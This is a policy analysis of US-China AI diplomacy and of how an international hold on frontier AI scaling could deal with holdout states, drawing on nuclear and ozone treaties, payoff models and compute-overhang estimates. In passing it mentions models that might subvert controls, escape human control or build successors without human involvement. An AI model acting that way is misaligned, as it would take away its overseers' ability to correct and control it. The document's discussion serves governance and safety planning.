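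The guardrails are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish them but did not list any. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned on the same day that regulation could hamper innovation.

### China's proposals and the dispute over chips

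China is much friendlier to international governance in general than the United States. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the United Nations on creating an international institution to govern AI, and calls for testing systems according to their level of risk. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

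None of these proposals would cap training compute or send foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Xi's words in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control repeated a phrase from the 2023 initiative and were not a new concession. Lonergan notes that China's current five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government can want both a larger role for the UN and a lead in AI, and only a hold would force it to choose between them.

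The 2023 initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and China sees American controls on chip exports as such measures. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators generally believe that further controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent's account partly supports this view. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip China may buy with a licence, while they tried to develop their own, but that they were probably many years behind.

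Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute remained unresolved after the talks. Brookings lists how chip controls relate to the AI dialogue among the questions the two governments still have to address.

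Export controls would become an urgent question in any negotiation over a hold. MIRI's draft requires each state to declare its chip clusters, and a Chinese declaration would show American officials how well the controls were working and where smuggled chips had gone. China would therefore have good reason to demand relief from the controls, or at least an amnesty for chips it already has, before making a declaration. But Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. An administration that believes this would be reluctant to relax the controls, or to accept a ceiling that let Chinese developers catch up while American ones waited.

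### Four tests

The table applies the four questions to each of these measures. It includes the export controls for comparison, although they are not an agreement.

| Measure | Binding? | Limits scaling? | Verifiable? | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | No | No method | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | Nothing concrete to check | None |
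| AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | No | Only whether meetings happen | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | No | No | No defined duty to report | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Only "morally" | No | Partly, by outside auditors | Companies should fix problems; no penalty |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | No sign of it; known from Bessent's spoken account | No | No method | None |
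| China's governance proposals | No | No | No method | None |
| American chip export controls | Yes, in American law | Yes, for China | Partly | Prosecution |

Of these measures, only the export controls limit anyone's ability to scale. The United States imposed them without China's consent, and they do not restrain American developers. Among the voluntary measures, the White House Accord comes closest to verification, but it is a promise between American companies and their own president.

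### Is there room to build confidence?

Lonergan thinks it is more useful to judge the September results as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals understand and communicate with each other, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to turn into a conflict. Both governments have a reason to want them. In a 2021 paper, China warned that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

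A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina gives the example of one country mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The expert considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower measures, such as exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel exercises, and ways to communicate about incidents. Two American articles published before the Washington summit reached similar conclusions. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought an agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries had plenty to discuss even though neither was ready to slow down.

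Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, were more pessimistic and predicted little agreement. The summit partly supported both views, since it produced a dialogue and a channel but no limits.

It is harder to judge whether small steps could lead to a binding agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. But both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened the two governments, so the hotline may have contributed little to the treaty. The treaty also exempted the tests that were hard to detect, and a similar exemption would be harder to make for AI training.

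Some of the proposed measures would still be useful preparation for a hold. Exchanges on evaluation could help the two countries agree on tests for a release condition, and joint exercises could show how quickly they respond to a reported breach. The main risk is that the new dialogue will end as the Geneva talks did, when one side gets a new government or changes its position. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of an AI incident, with a deadline for reporting one, would be a small result, but the first sign that either government will accept a specific duty to the other on AI.

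## When one state's refusal blocks everyone

If AI scaling can resume only after every state whose participation matters has signed an agreement, any one of them can prevent it by refusing, however good everyone else's safety cases are. A state that refuses is called a holdout.

One state's refusal can do harm in two ways. If the holdout is not scaling either, perhaps because it has few chips, waiting for its signature lets one government freeze frontier AI worldwide, with little or no extra safety in return. If the holdout has plenty of chips and is using them, waiting lets it take the lead, and the states that worried enough to stop lose their influence over what comes next. Dropping the requirement for its signature would end the freeze but also remove one of the holdout's reasons to sign.

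The damage depends largely on how many chips the holdout has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. These shares give a rough idea of the agreement's coverage, meaning how much of the relevant capacity it includes.

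| Who stays outside | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The United States | 28% |
| China | 90% |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 82% |

A refusal by the United States would weaken an agreement much more than a refusal by China, the holdout Americans usually discuss. The current US administration rejects global governance of AI on principle.

A state outside the agreement can also cause problems without building anything dangerous itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the institute's draft agreement, points out that companies in member states could move forbidden research there, and that a few emigrating researchers could greatly strengthen a weak programme. Members would have to pay to monitor the outsider. Its scientists could keep improving chips and algorithms until much smaller clusters became dangerous. If the outsider then raced to build superintelligence, members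 with their own chips might doubt that anyone could stop it, and so abandon the agreement and join the race.

### Why states refuse

Some governments refuse because they don't trust the others to hold back too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, expects this distrust between Washington and Beijing to last. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which kinds of development must slow or pause when those signs appear. They would not have to agree on values or a general speed limit. This requires less agreement than a full hold, but each side would still need to see whether the warning signs had appeared in the other country.

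Distrust is harder to overcome when a proposal includes penalties. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry criticised the essay within two days. A plan under which both countries slow down but only one loses access to chips can easily look like containment.

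Other governments refuse in order to bargain. They might want money, a seat on the governing council or relief from export controls. When every state must sign, the last one to do so can demand the most, because the other signatures are worthless without its own. If the agreement is worth a total of 100 to the other members, the last state can demand almost 100 for joining, so each state has a reason to wait until the end.

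A free rider welcomes the others' restraint but would rather not share the burden. The MIRI team expects small countries to hesitate over the expense of monitoring. It also expects companies outside the agreement to undercut those inside, and the companies inside to then lobby their own governments to stay out.

Finally, a state that lags in AI may want the hold to last. If scaling cannot resume until that state ratifies the agreement, it can prolong the hold by never ratifying, while praising the agreement's aims in public.

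| Motive | What might change the state's mind |
|---|---|
| Distrust | Inspections that work in both directions |
| Bargaining | A concession, or a rule that makes its signature unnecessary |
| Free riding | Benefits for members only, or penalties for outsiders |
| Prolonging the hold | A rule under which refusing no longer prolongs it |

Other states can't easily tell these motives apart, because a government that wants more concessions has good reason to claim distrust. They could test that claim by offering the inspections the government says it needs. If it immediately finds a new objection, distrust was probably not the main problem.

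### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how badly a requirement for unanimity can go wrong. The treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a named list have ratified it. These were the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The negotiators wanted every country that might build a bomb to be bound from the start, and they kept the rule even though India had made clear that it would not sign.

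Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. A statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, including 35 of the required 44. That leaves nine states missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.
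- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The number of missing states has recently gone up. Older lists, including the one from Reaching Critical Will, give only eight because they leave out Russia. Some of the missing states seem to be waiting for each other. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, many observers think China is waiting for the United States, and Pakistan has long linked its position to India's. The states that have ratified hold regular conferences to urge the others to ratify, but they cannot waive the condition. In its report on 2025, the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty, still described bringing it into force as a central priority.

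The treaty has nevertheless achieved a great deal. The CTBTO has built more than 300 stations and laboratories that look for the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. In a 2021 appeal, the UN described the network as proven and able to monitor tests anywhere in real time (Global Issues, *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty*, 2021). The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested between then and 2025. The treaty doesn't fully explain this decline, since Washington and Moscow had already stopped testing in the early 1990s.

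The veto still limits verification. The network can detect suspicious activity, but members can't demand an inspection of the site until the treaty is in force.

Governments waiting for a reluctant state could likewise set up a chip register and practise inspections before an AI agreement takes effect. Relying on an informal norm against scaling would be riskier. The leading nuclear powers had already tested their weapons many times and could do without more tests, but a hold on AI would require governments and companies to give up something they still badly want.

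### The ozone treaty's alternative

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was much harder for one state to block. It could take effect in January 1989 if at least eleven states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The protocol did not name any state that had to ratify it.

It also penalized countries that stayed outside by restricting their trade. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later restrictions covered exports and some products containing the chemicals. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer left to trade with. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to help poorer countries pay for phasing out the chemicals, and China and India joined over the next two years. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

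This success came partly because companies could develop substitute chemicals at a tolerable cost. A government that gives up frontier AI has no substitute for it. The entry rule could still be useful. If an AI agreement required its members to hold a combined two thirds of the world's computing capacity, the United States could meet that threshold alone, and any eleven states that included it could start without China. If the threshold were 95 percent, both would have to join, but a state with 2 percent could no longer block the agreement.

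It may be simpler to require the United States and China by name, plus other states that together hold a large share of the remaining capacity. This would leave two vetoes instead of 44, and both countries already have a veto in practice.

### Minimum participation and clubs

The economist Scott Barrett studied why countries join environmental agreements that they could more cheaply leave to others. A simplified version of the problem has ten identical states. Holding back costs a state 5, but it benefits all ten states, including itself, by 2 each. If *k* states hold, the payoffs are

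member: 2*k* − 5

outsider: 2*k*

| States holding | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

The states do best as a group if all ten hold, but any one of them could then raise its payoff from 15 to 18 by leaving. Members continue to gain by leaving until only three are left. If one of those three left, the other two would do better to give up too, and everyone would get nothing. That threat keeps the three together, but seven states are outside. Barrett found that in models like this one, large agreements usually last only when they add little to what states would have done anyway.

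A minimum participation rule changes this. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten states have joined, a state that stays out gets 0 instead of 18, so joining is clearly better. But suppose one state expects to win an AI race and would lose 25 by holding back. Joining would leave it with 20 − 25 = −5, so it refuses, and the other nine also get 0. If the threshold had been nine, they could have gone ahead and received 13 each. None of the nine would want to leave, because leaving would end the agreement. The rule therefore works well if its drafters know how many states are truly unwilling to join, but fails if they underestimate that number.

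William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed that countries form a climate club whose members charge a tariff on imports from everyone outside it. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 would stop an ordinary state from leaving a complete agreement. The reluctant state would join the other nine only if the penalty exceeded 23, the difference between its payoff of 18 outside and −5 inside. Nordhaus found in simulations that even small tariffs could hold a large club together, but that this became harder with deeper required cuts in emissions.

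The rules against money laundering work partly like a club. The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Banks are wary of dealing with countries on its blacklist, so refusing to follow the standards is expensive even for a government that never wanted them.

The ten-state example is too optimistic about AI in assuming that the world gets nine tenths of the benefit when nine states hold back. If the tenth can build a dangerous system alone, the others' restraint may only delay it. Smallpox posed a similar problem, because one country that failed to eliminate the disease could reinfect all the others. An AI agreement therefore needs every state that could soon build such a system, but it can do without many of the others. A minimum based on computing capacity reflects this need much better than one based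 on the number of signatures.

### How much time a partial pause buys

The danger of waiting depends on how quickly an outsider could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months, and that a joint pause with China would gain a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. They add that nobody knows how much longer it would then take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

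Newer estimates of the American lead over China vary widely. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts it at six to nine months, even after impressive Chinese releases, in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says the lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has a stake in its estimate, but the estimates also differ because there is no agreed way to measure a lead.

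How long the United States could pause depends on more than its current lead over China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it matters more how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. China's capability comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American sources, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to distil and might slow down too. An American pause could then last longer than the current lead suggests, but only if the companies also kept their unreleased models and methods secret.

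These newer estimates are for a pause by the United States alone. The most ambitious figure for a joint pause is the ten-year delay in Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents in full in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a forecast. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Its delay is about five times as long as Scher and colleagues expect from a joint pause without wider enforcement, so the two governments would have to spend much of that decade keeping everyone else from overtaking them.

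### What works against a small state

If the United States and China agreed, they could offer smaller countries a lot. The MIRI team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. The founders would also pay for most of the early monitoring, so poorer countries could join later at little cost. This should be enough to persuade many free riders to join, since they would get better AI services inside the agreement than they could build outside it.

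Security guarantees could help win over a government that wants advanced AI because it fears a neighbour. American protection helped persuade Japan and South Korea not to build nuclear weapons. But Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. After that, a small state would reasonably want troops or a formal alliance as well as a promise.

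If offers fail, the coalition can withhold chips. The supply chain is so narrow that outsiders would struggle to make their own, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. The MIRI team expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage with better algorithms. That estimate may be optimistic, given Epoch AI's best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. But much of that progress came from companies that had enormous clusters and published their ideas or released their models, and a hold would largely stop those publications and releases.

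Sanctions have a mixed record. They did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, though the MIRI team cites them as a precedent. Sanctions probably work better as a threat to countries with a lot of trade to lose. The United Arab Emirates, for example, buys its most advanced AI chips from American companies and sells much of its oil in Asia, so it would find it very hard to defy Washington and Beijing together.

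The last step in the MIRI team's plan is the Protective Actions described earlier. Force can delay a program in a state that cannot easily retaliate, as sabotage did in Iran. But few holdouts would have enough chips to justify the risk of war if the coalition had already cut off their supply.

### What works against a great power

Most of these remedies are much weaker against China or the United States. Neither needs access to another country's clusters, and no ally is strong enough to guarantee either one's security against the other. Threats of force against a nuclear power are also hard to believe. If the United States were the holdout, Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying it with processors and chip-making machines. But both depend on American protection, and the 72 percent of capacity already in the country would keep running.

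Chip controls are the strongest tool the United States has against China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under two policies. In one, Trump takes a transactional approach that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the United States strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200 sales to China.

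| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls help most if China struggles to make its own chips. If its industry does well, the American advantage falls to five times even with strict controls. The controls don't stop China from scaling in either case, so they can make waiting less dangerous for the United States but can't substitute for China signing an agreement. Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict and looser controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation too much to commit fully to strict enforcement.

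The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for China's agreement. This is one of the few benefits that only the United States can offer China, and it would suit a government that was refusing in order to bargain. But the concession would be hard to take back, because China could keep using the chips it had bought if it later left the agreement. A safer offer would be chips that stay in declared facilities under joint inspection, or rented access to chips that the United States could end if China broke the rules.

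Tighter controls may deepen China's distrust, while looser ones would reduce the lead that lets the United States wait. Neither government can force the other to sign, so an agreement depends on persuading both that an uncontrolled race is worse for them than inspections. Wagman thinks they have enough common ground to agree, since neither would benefit from losing control of its own systems.

### Does waiting favour authoritarian states?

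The most common political objection to an international condition is that democracies would comply while authoritarian governments used the time to overtake them. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic argues that whichever political systems lead in AI can shape the rules and norms for everyone. Authoritarian states may also be able to cheat more easily, since their whistleblowers face greater risks.

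Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that this argument is wrong about what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States had more. The comparison is a useful warning that fear can distort estimates, but it can't show that today's estimates are wrong.

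Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that the United States' lead in computing power matters more than a lead of a few months in research, because it has about nine times as much as China, which would take years to match. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers, but with diminishing returns, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability.

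On these figures, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29 percent, of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could also recover from a small mistake. If the Chinese laboratory got three months ahead, the American one could return to full speed, gain 0.9 months of progress on its rival every month, and catch up in a little over three months. This calculation assumes that neither side speeds up as its AI improves. If AI soon does most AI research, the leader's advantage might grow faster than the follower could close it.

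Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The ratio shrinks if several American companies each spend half a unit, or if China pools its chips for one project while American companies keep competing.

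Parrack also doubts that racing protects the American lead. If Chinese agents can steal a model's weights, they can erase most of that lead overnight, and a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. Racing is also not always faster, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

These are good replies to the claim that any slowdown means China wins, but they support pacing, in which American companies keep improving their models, but more slowly than they could. A hold would stop that progress. A country with nine times as many chips as its rival could restart strongly after a long hold, but it could not stay ahead if the rival kept scaling in the meantime.

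Advocates of a halt instead argue that winning the race is no use to a democracy if nobody can control the result. The MIRI team holds that an unaligned superintelligence threatens everyone equally, whoever builds it. This argument is persuasive if control is very unlikely, but Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and someone who agrees has good reason to care who wins the race.

The authoritarian objection is weak against a joint hold with good verification, because China would have to stop too. It is much stronger against a US promise to wait indefinitely for China to sign, since China could then scale freely and decide when the United States may resume. It would be safer for the United States to offer a short, fixed hold, perhaps two months, and extend it only if China had also stopped and admitted inspectors. If the offer failed, the United States would still be roughly level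 with China, even on the lowest estimate of its lead, and would have learned something about why China was refusing.

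## Resuming in stages while some states stay outside

If China refused to sign, the United States and its allies could still resume scaling in stages, each with a higher permitted level of training and its own conditions. This would let them avoid both waiting indefinitely and returning to an unrestricted race. A state outside the agreement could not block the first stages, but it might still block the last one, depending on how the members wrote the conditions.

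### Coverage by chips instead of countries

One condition for each step could be that the agreement covers a minimum share of computing capacity, regardless of how many states have signed. On the Epoch AI figures in the previous section, American membership would add 72 percentage points of coverage, Chinese membership would add 10, and all other states together would add 18.

Only chips that inspectors can check should count. If inspectors could account for 80 percent of American chips, the United States would contribute about 58 points instead of 72. This rule would give members that wanted to reach the next step a reason to open more data centres to inspection.

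High coverage can still leave a dangerous rival outside. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and a coalition of every state except China would cover 90 percent. But if the other 10 percent amounted to two million chips as fast as an H100, China could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a day and a half at the rate assumed earlier. Members would therefore need to estimate what the strongest outsider can build, as well as their own coverage.

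The table gives an invented example of such a ladder. Its limits are in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a run with algorithms three times as efficient counts as three times as large. The limit during the hold is 1.

| Training limit | Coverage | Share of staged breaches inspectors can find | Safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | Above 75% | Reviewers accept a safety case for each run |
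| 9 | 80% | Above 85% | Models from the previous step also behaved as their developers predicted |
| 27 | 85% | Above 90% | Reviewers from several member states also rule out attempts by models to subvert controls |
| 56 | 95% | Above 95% | Outside scientists have also reproduced the evidence that the alignment methods work |

To show with 95 percent confidence that they find more than 75 percent of breaches, inspectors would have to find 11 out of 11 in a trial. For the last step, they would have to find 59 out of 59.

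The United States has to be a member from the start, because all other states together have only 28 percent of capacity. The second and third steps are possible without China if enough other states join. The fourth step requires China, so China could still block the highest limit, but by then the members could have raised their training limit 27-fold.

The limit also has to be able to fall. In this example, it might drop by one step if inspectors failed a repeat trial, if reviewers withdrew a safety finding, or if departures took coverage more than five points below the requirement. The five-point margin would stop a small member from threatening to lower everyone's limit by leaving. If coverage were 86 percent at the third step and a state with 4 percent left, the limit would not change.

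A fall in coverage should be treated differently when it results from growth outside the agreement. It should block the next step and prompt the members to review their chip controls, but it should not by itself lower the limit. Suppose China is outside with 10 percent of capacity and doubles its chips while the members add none. Coverage drops from 90 to about 82 percent although every member has kept the rules. If that alone could lower the limit, a state outside the agreement could restrict its rivals by building data centres.

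Models that developers trained under the higher limit would still exist after the members lowered it. The members would also have to restrict the use of those models, perhaps to safety testing in a secure facility, until they raised the limit again.

### What builds up during a hold

The steps in the example are threefold because the potential for a large jump in capability can build up during a hold. Even if nobody trains a larger model, manufacturers may keep making chips and researchers may keep improving algorithms. This unused potential is called overhang. If a hold ended all at once, developers could use all of it in their first training runs.

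As an illustration, assume that the computing power available for training grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, and after a two-year hold the possible jump is

(2.5 × 3)² ≈ 56

Three threefold steps raise the limit to 27 times its starting level, and a fourth step of about twofold allows the rest of the increase. Reviewers can examine the models from each step before they approve the next, which they could not do if developers made the whole jump at once.

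But chips and algorithms keep improving while reviewers work. At a growth rate of 7.5-fold a year, effective compute triples every six and a half months. If the members take the first step immediately and another every three months, they need six steps over 15 months to clear the overhang, compared with four steps if chips and algorithms had stopped improving. With six months between steps they need more than 16 years, and with seven months they never catch up. Thorough reviews could therefore leave the members with a permanent overhang, which anyone who broke the agreement could use.

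Limits on research and chip production would give the reviewers more time.

| During a two-year hold | Stored jump | Threefold steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5× a year, algorithms 10× | 625-fold | 6 |
| Compute grows 2.5× a year, algorithms 3× | 56-fold | 4 |
| Compute grows 2.5× a year, algorithms 1.5× | 14-fold | 3 |
| Compute grows 2.5× a year, algorithms do not improve | 6-fold | 2 |
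| Compute does not grow, algorithms improve 1.5× a year | 2-fold | 1 |

If research limits cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to 1.5-fold, effective compute would triple every ten months instead of every six and a half. But the same limits might slow alignment research, as critics of MIRI's draft have objected.

The calculation assumes that developers could put all the extra computing power into a single training run. In practice they would use much of it to serve customers, and companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models. Some improvements in algorithms also appear only in very large runs, so a hold might store up less than a 56-fold increase. But the first large run after a hold would combine two years of ideas that nobody had tested together at that scale, so its result could be surprising even if the average estimate was right.

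### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Amodei's plan is the most prominent one for acting before every state has joined. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, while training and technical progress continue. The plan is therefore an example of restraint under partial coverage. It does not start from a hold, so it does not cover how to end one.

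The September 2026 essay sets out three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
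3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with proper attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei argues that unless China takes part, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasoning. He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could give China military dominance over democracies, for example through AI-driven drones.

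Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the claim about dominance is asserted more than demonstrated. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and a drone fleet needs all of those. Bauschard also notices that Amodei's essay says AI may escape human control when it discusses safety, but seems to treat the same systems as obedient tools of the state when it discusses China. This is a fair criticism of how Amodei describes the danger, but it weakens the rule itself less, because a government that is unsure what a lead is worth may still prefer not to lose it.

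Chinese researchers quoted by Stan object that the third step seeks cooperation and containment at once. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) adds that China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering. Singer doubts this position is permanent and thinks it may change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### The November speed limits

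In the sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company that develops a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

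The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Companies have long used AI for small parts of this work, such as filtering data, and Amodei does not want to ban that. The danger is a model that builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Delaying each cycle gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor.

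In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how much time this would gain. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and the first row rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
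|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment. It is also delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest phase of training) by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. A staged plan that pauses only large training runs therefore achieves little if researchers can use the time to advance their other work.

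Amodei wrote in the same essay that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, but has since qualified this. Betz (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he doubts that such an agreement would last and prefers broader measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation. Amodei thus treats an agreement with China as a condition for starting a halt, whereas in the proposals for a hold it is a condition for ending one.

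### How long a lead lasts

Amodei's rule about the lead can be put into a simple model. Suppose a coalition is six months ahead of a holdout, meaning that the holdout would need six months at full speed to reach the coalition's present level. If full speed is 1, then

months until the holdout catches up = lead ÷ (holdout's speed − coalition's speed)

If the coalition slows to half speed and the holdout does not slow, the holdout catches up in 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months. If chip controls cut the holdout's speed to 0.7 of full speed, it needs 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months.

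| Coalition's speed | Holdout's speed | Holdout catches up after | Delay to the coalition's progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0 | 0.7 | 8.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Never | 3.6 months for every year |

The first two rows match Amodei's rule. When the holdout runs at full speed, the coalition can delay its own progress by six months before losing its lead, whether it stops completely or slows down. Slowing down spreads the same delay over a longer period. Once chip controls slow the holdout, the length of the delay depends on the coalition's speed. The coalition gains 8.6 months if it stops and 15 months if it runs at half speed. If it matches the holdout's reduced speed, it can keep both its lead and its slower pace.

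The result depends heavily on the size of the lead. The 12 and 30 months become 6 and 15 with a three-month lead, and 18 and 45 with a nine-month lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety. Six months would now be two thirds of the American lead at the upper end of recent estimates, and more than the entire lead at the lower end. Lifland estimates a delay of up to five months for the proposed waiting period, which fits within a six-month lead but not a lead of two or three months.

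Cutting a holdout's speed to 0.7 would not be easy. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, which means speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. On that basis, controls would have to halve the holdout's computing power. Rhodium Group's figures for 2030 suggest that this is possible but not certain. Strict enforcement would leave China with about 30 percent of the computing power it would have under a looser policy if its own chip production grows slowly, or 60 percent if it grows quickly, for speeds of about 0.54 and 0.77. Against a coalition at half speed, a holdout at 0.77 would close a six-month gap in about 22 months, while one at 0.54 would need more than a decade.

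These estimates assume that the controls work. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that important technology still leaks to China and that American chips have helped Chinese developers catch up. If controls held a rival to 0.7 of full speed for a year and then failed completely, it would catch a half-speed coalition after about 19 months instead of 30.

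The holdout may slow down if the coalition gives it less to copy. If 40 percent of the holdout's progress came from following the coalition's releases, halving the coalition's speed would cut the holdout's to 80 percent of its previous level, and the gap would last 20 months even without chip controls. A newsletter article called *America First* calls this dependence speculative and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models. The coalition needs some idea of this share to choose a sensible speed.

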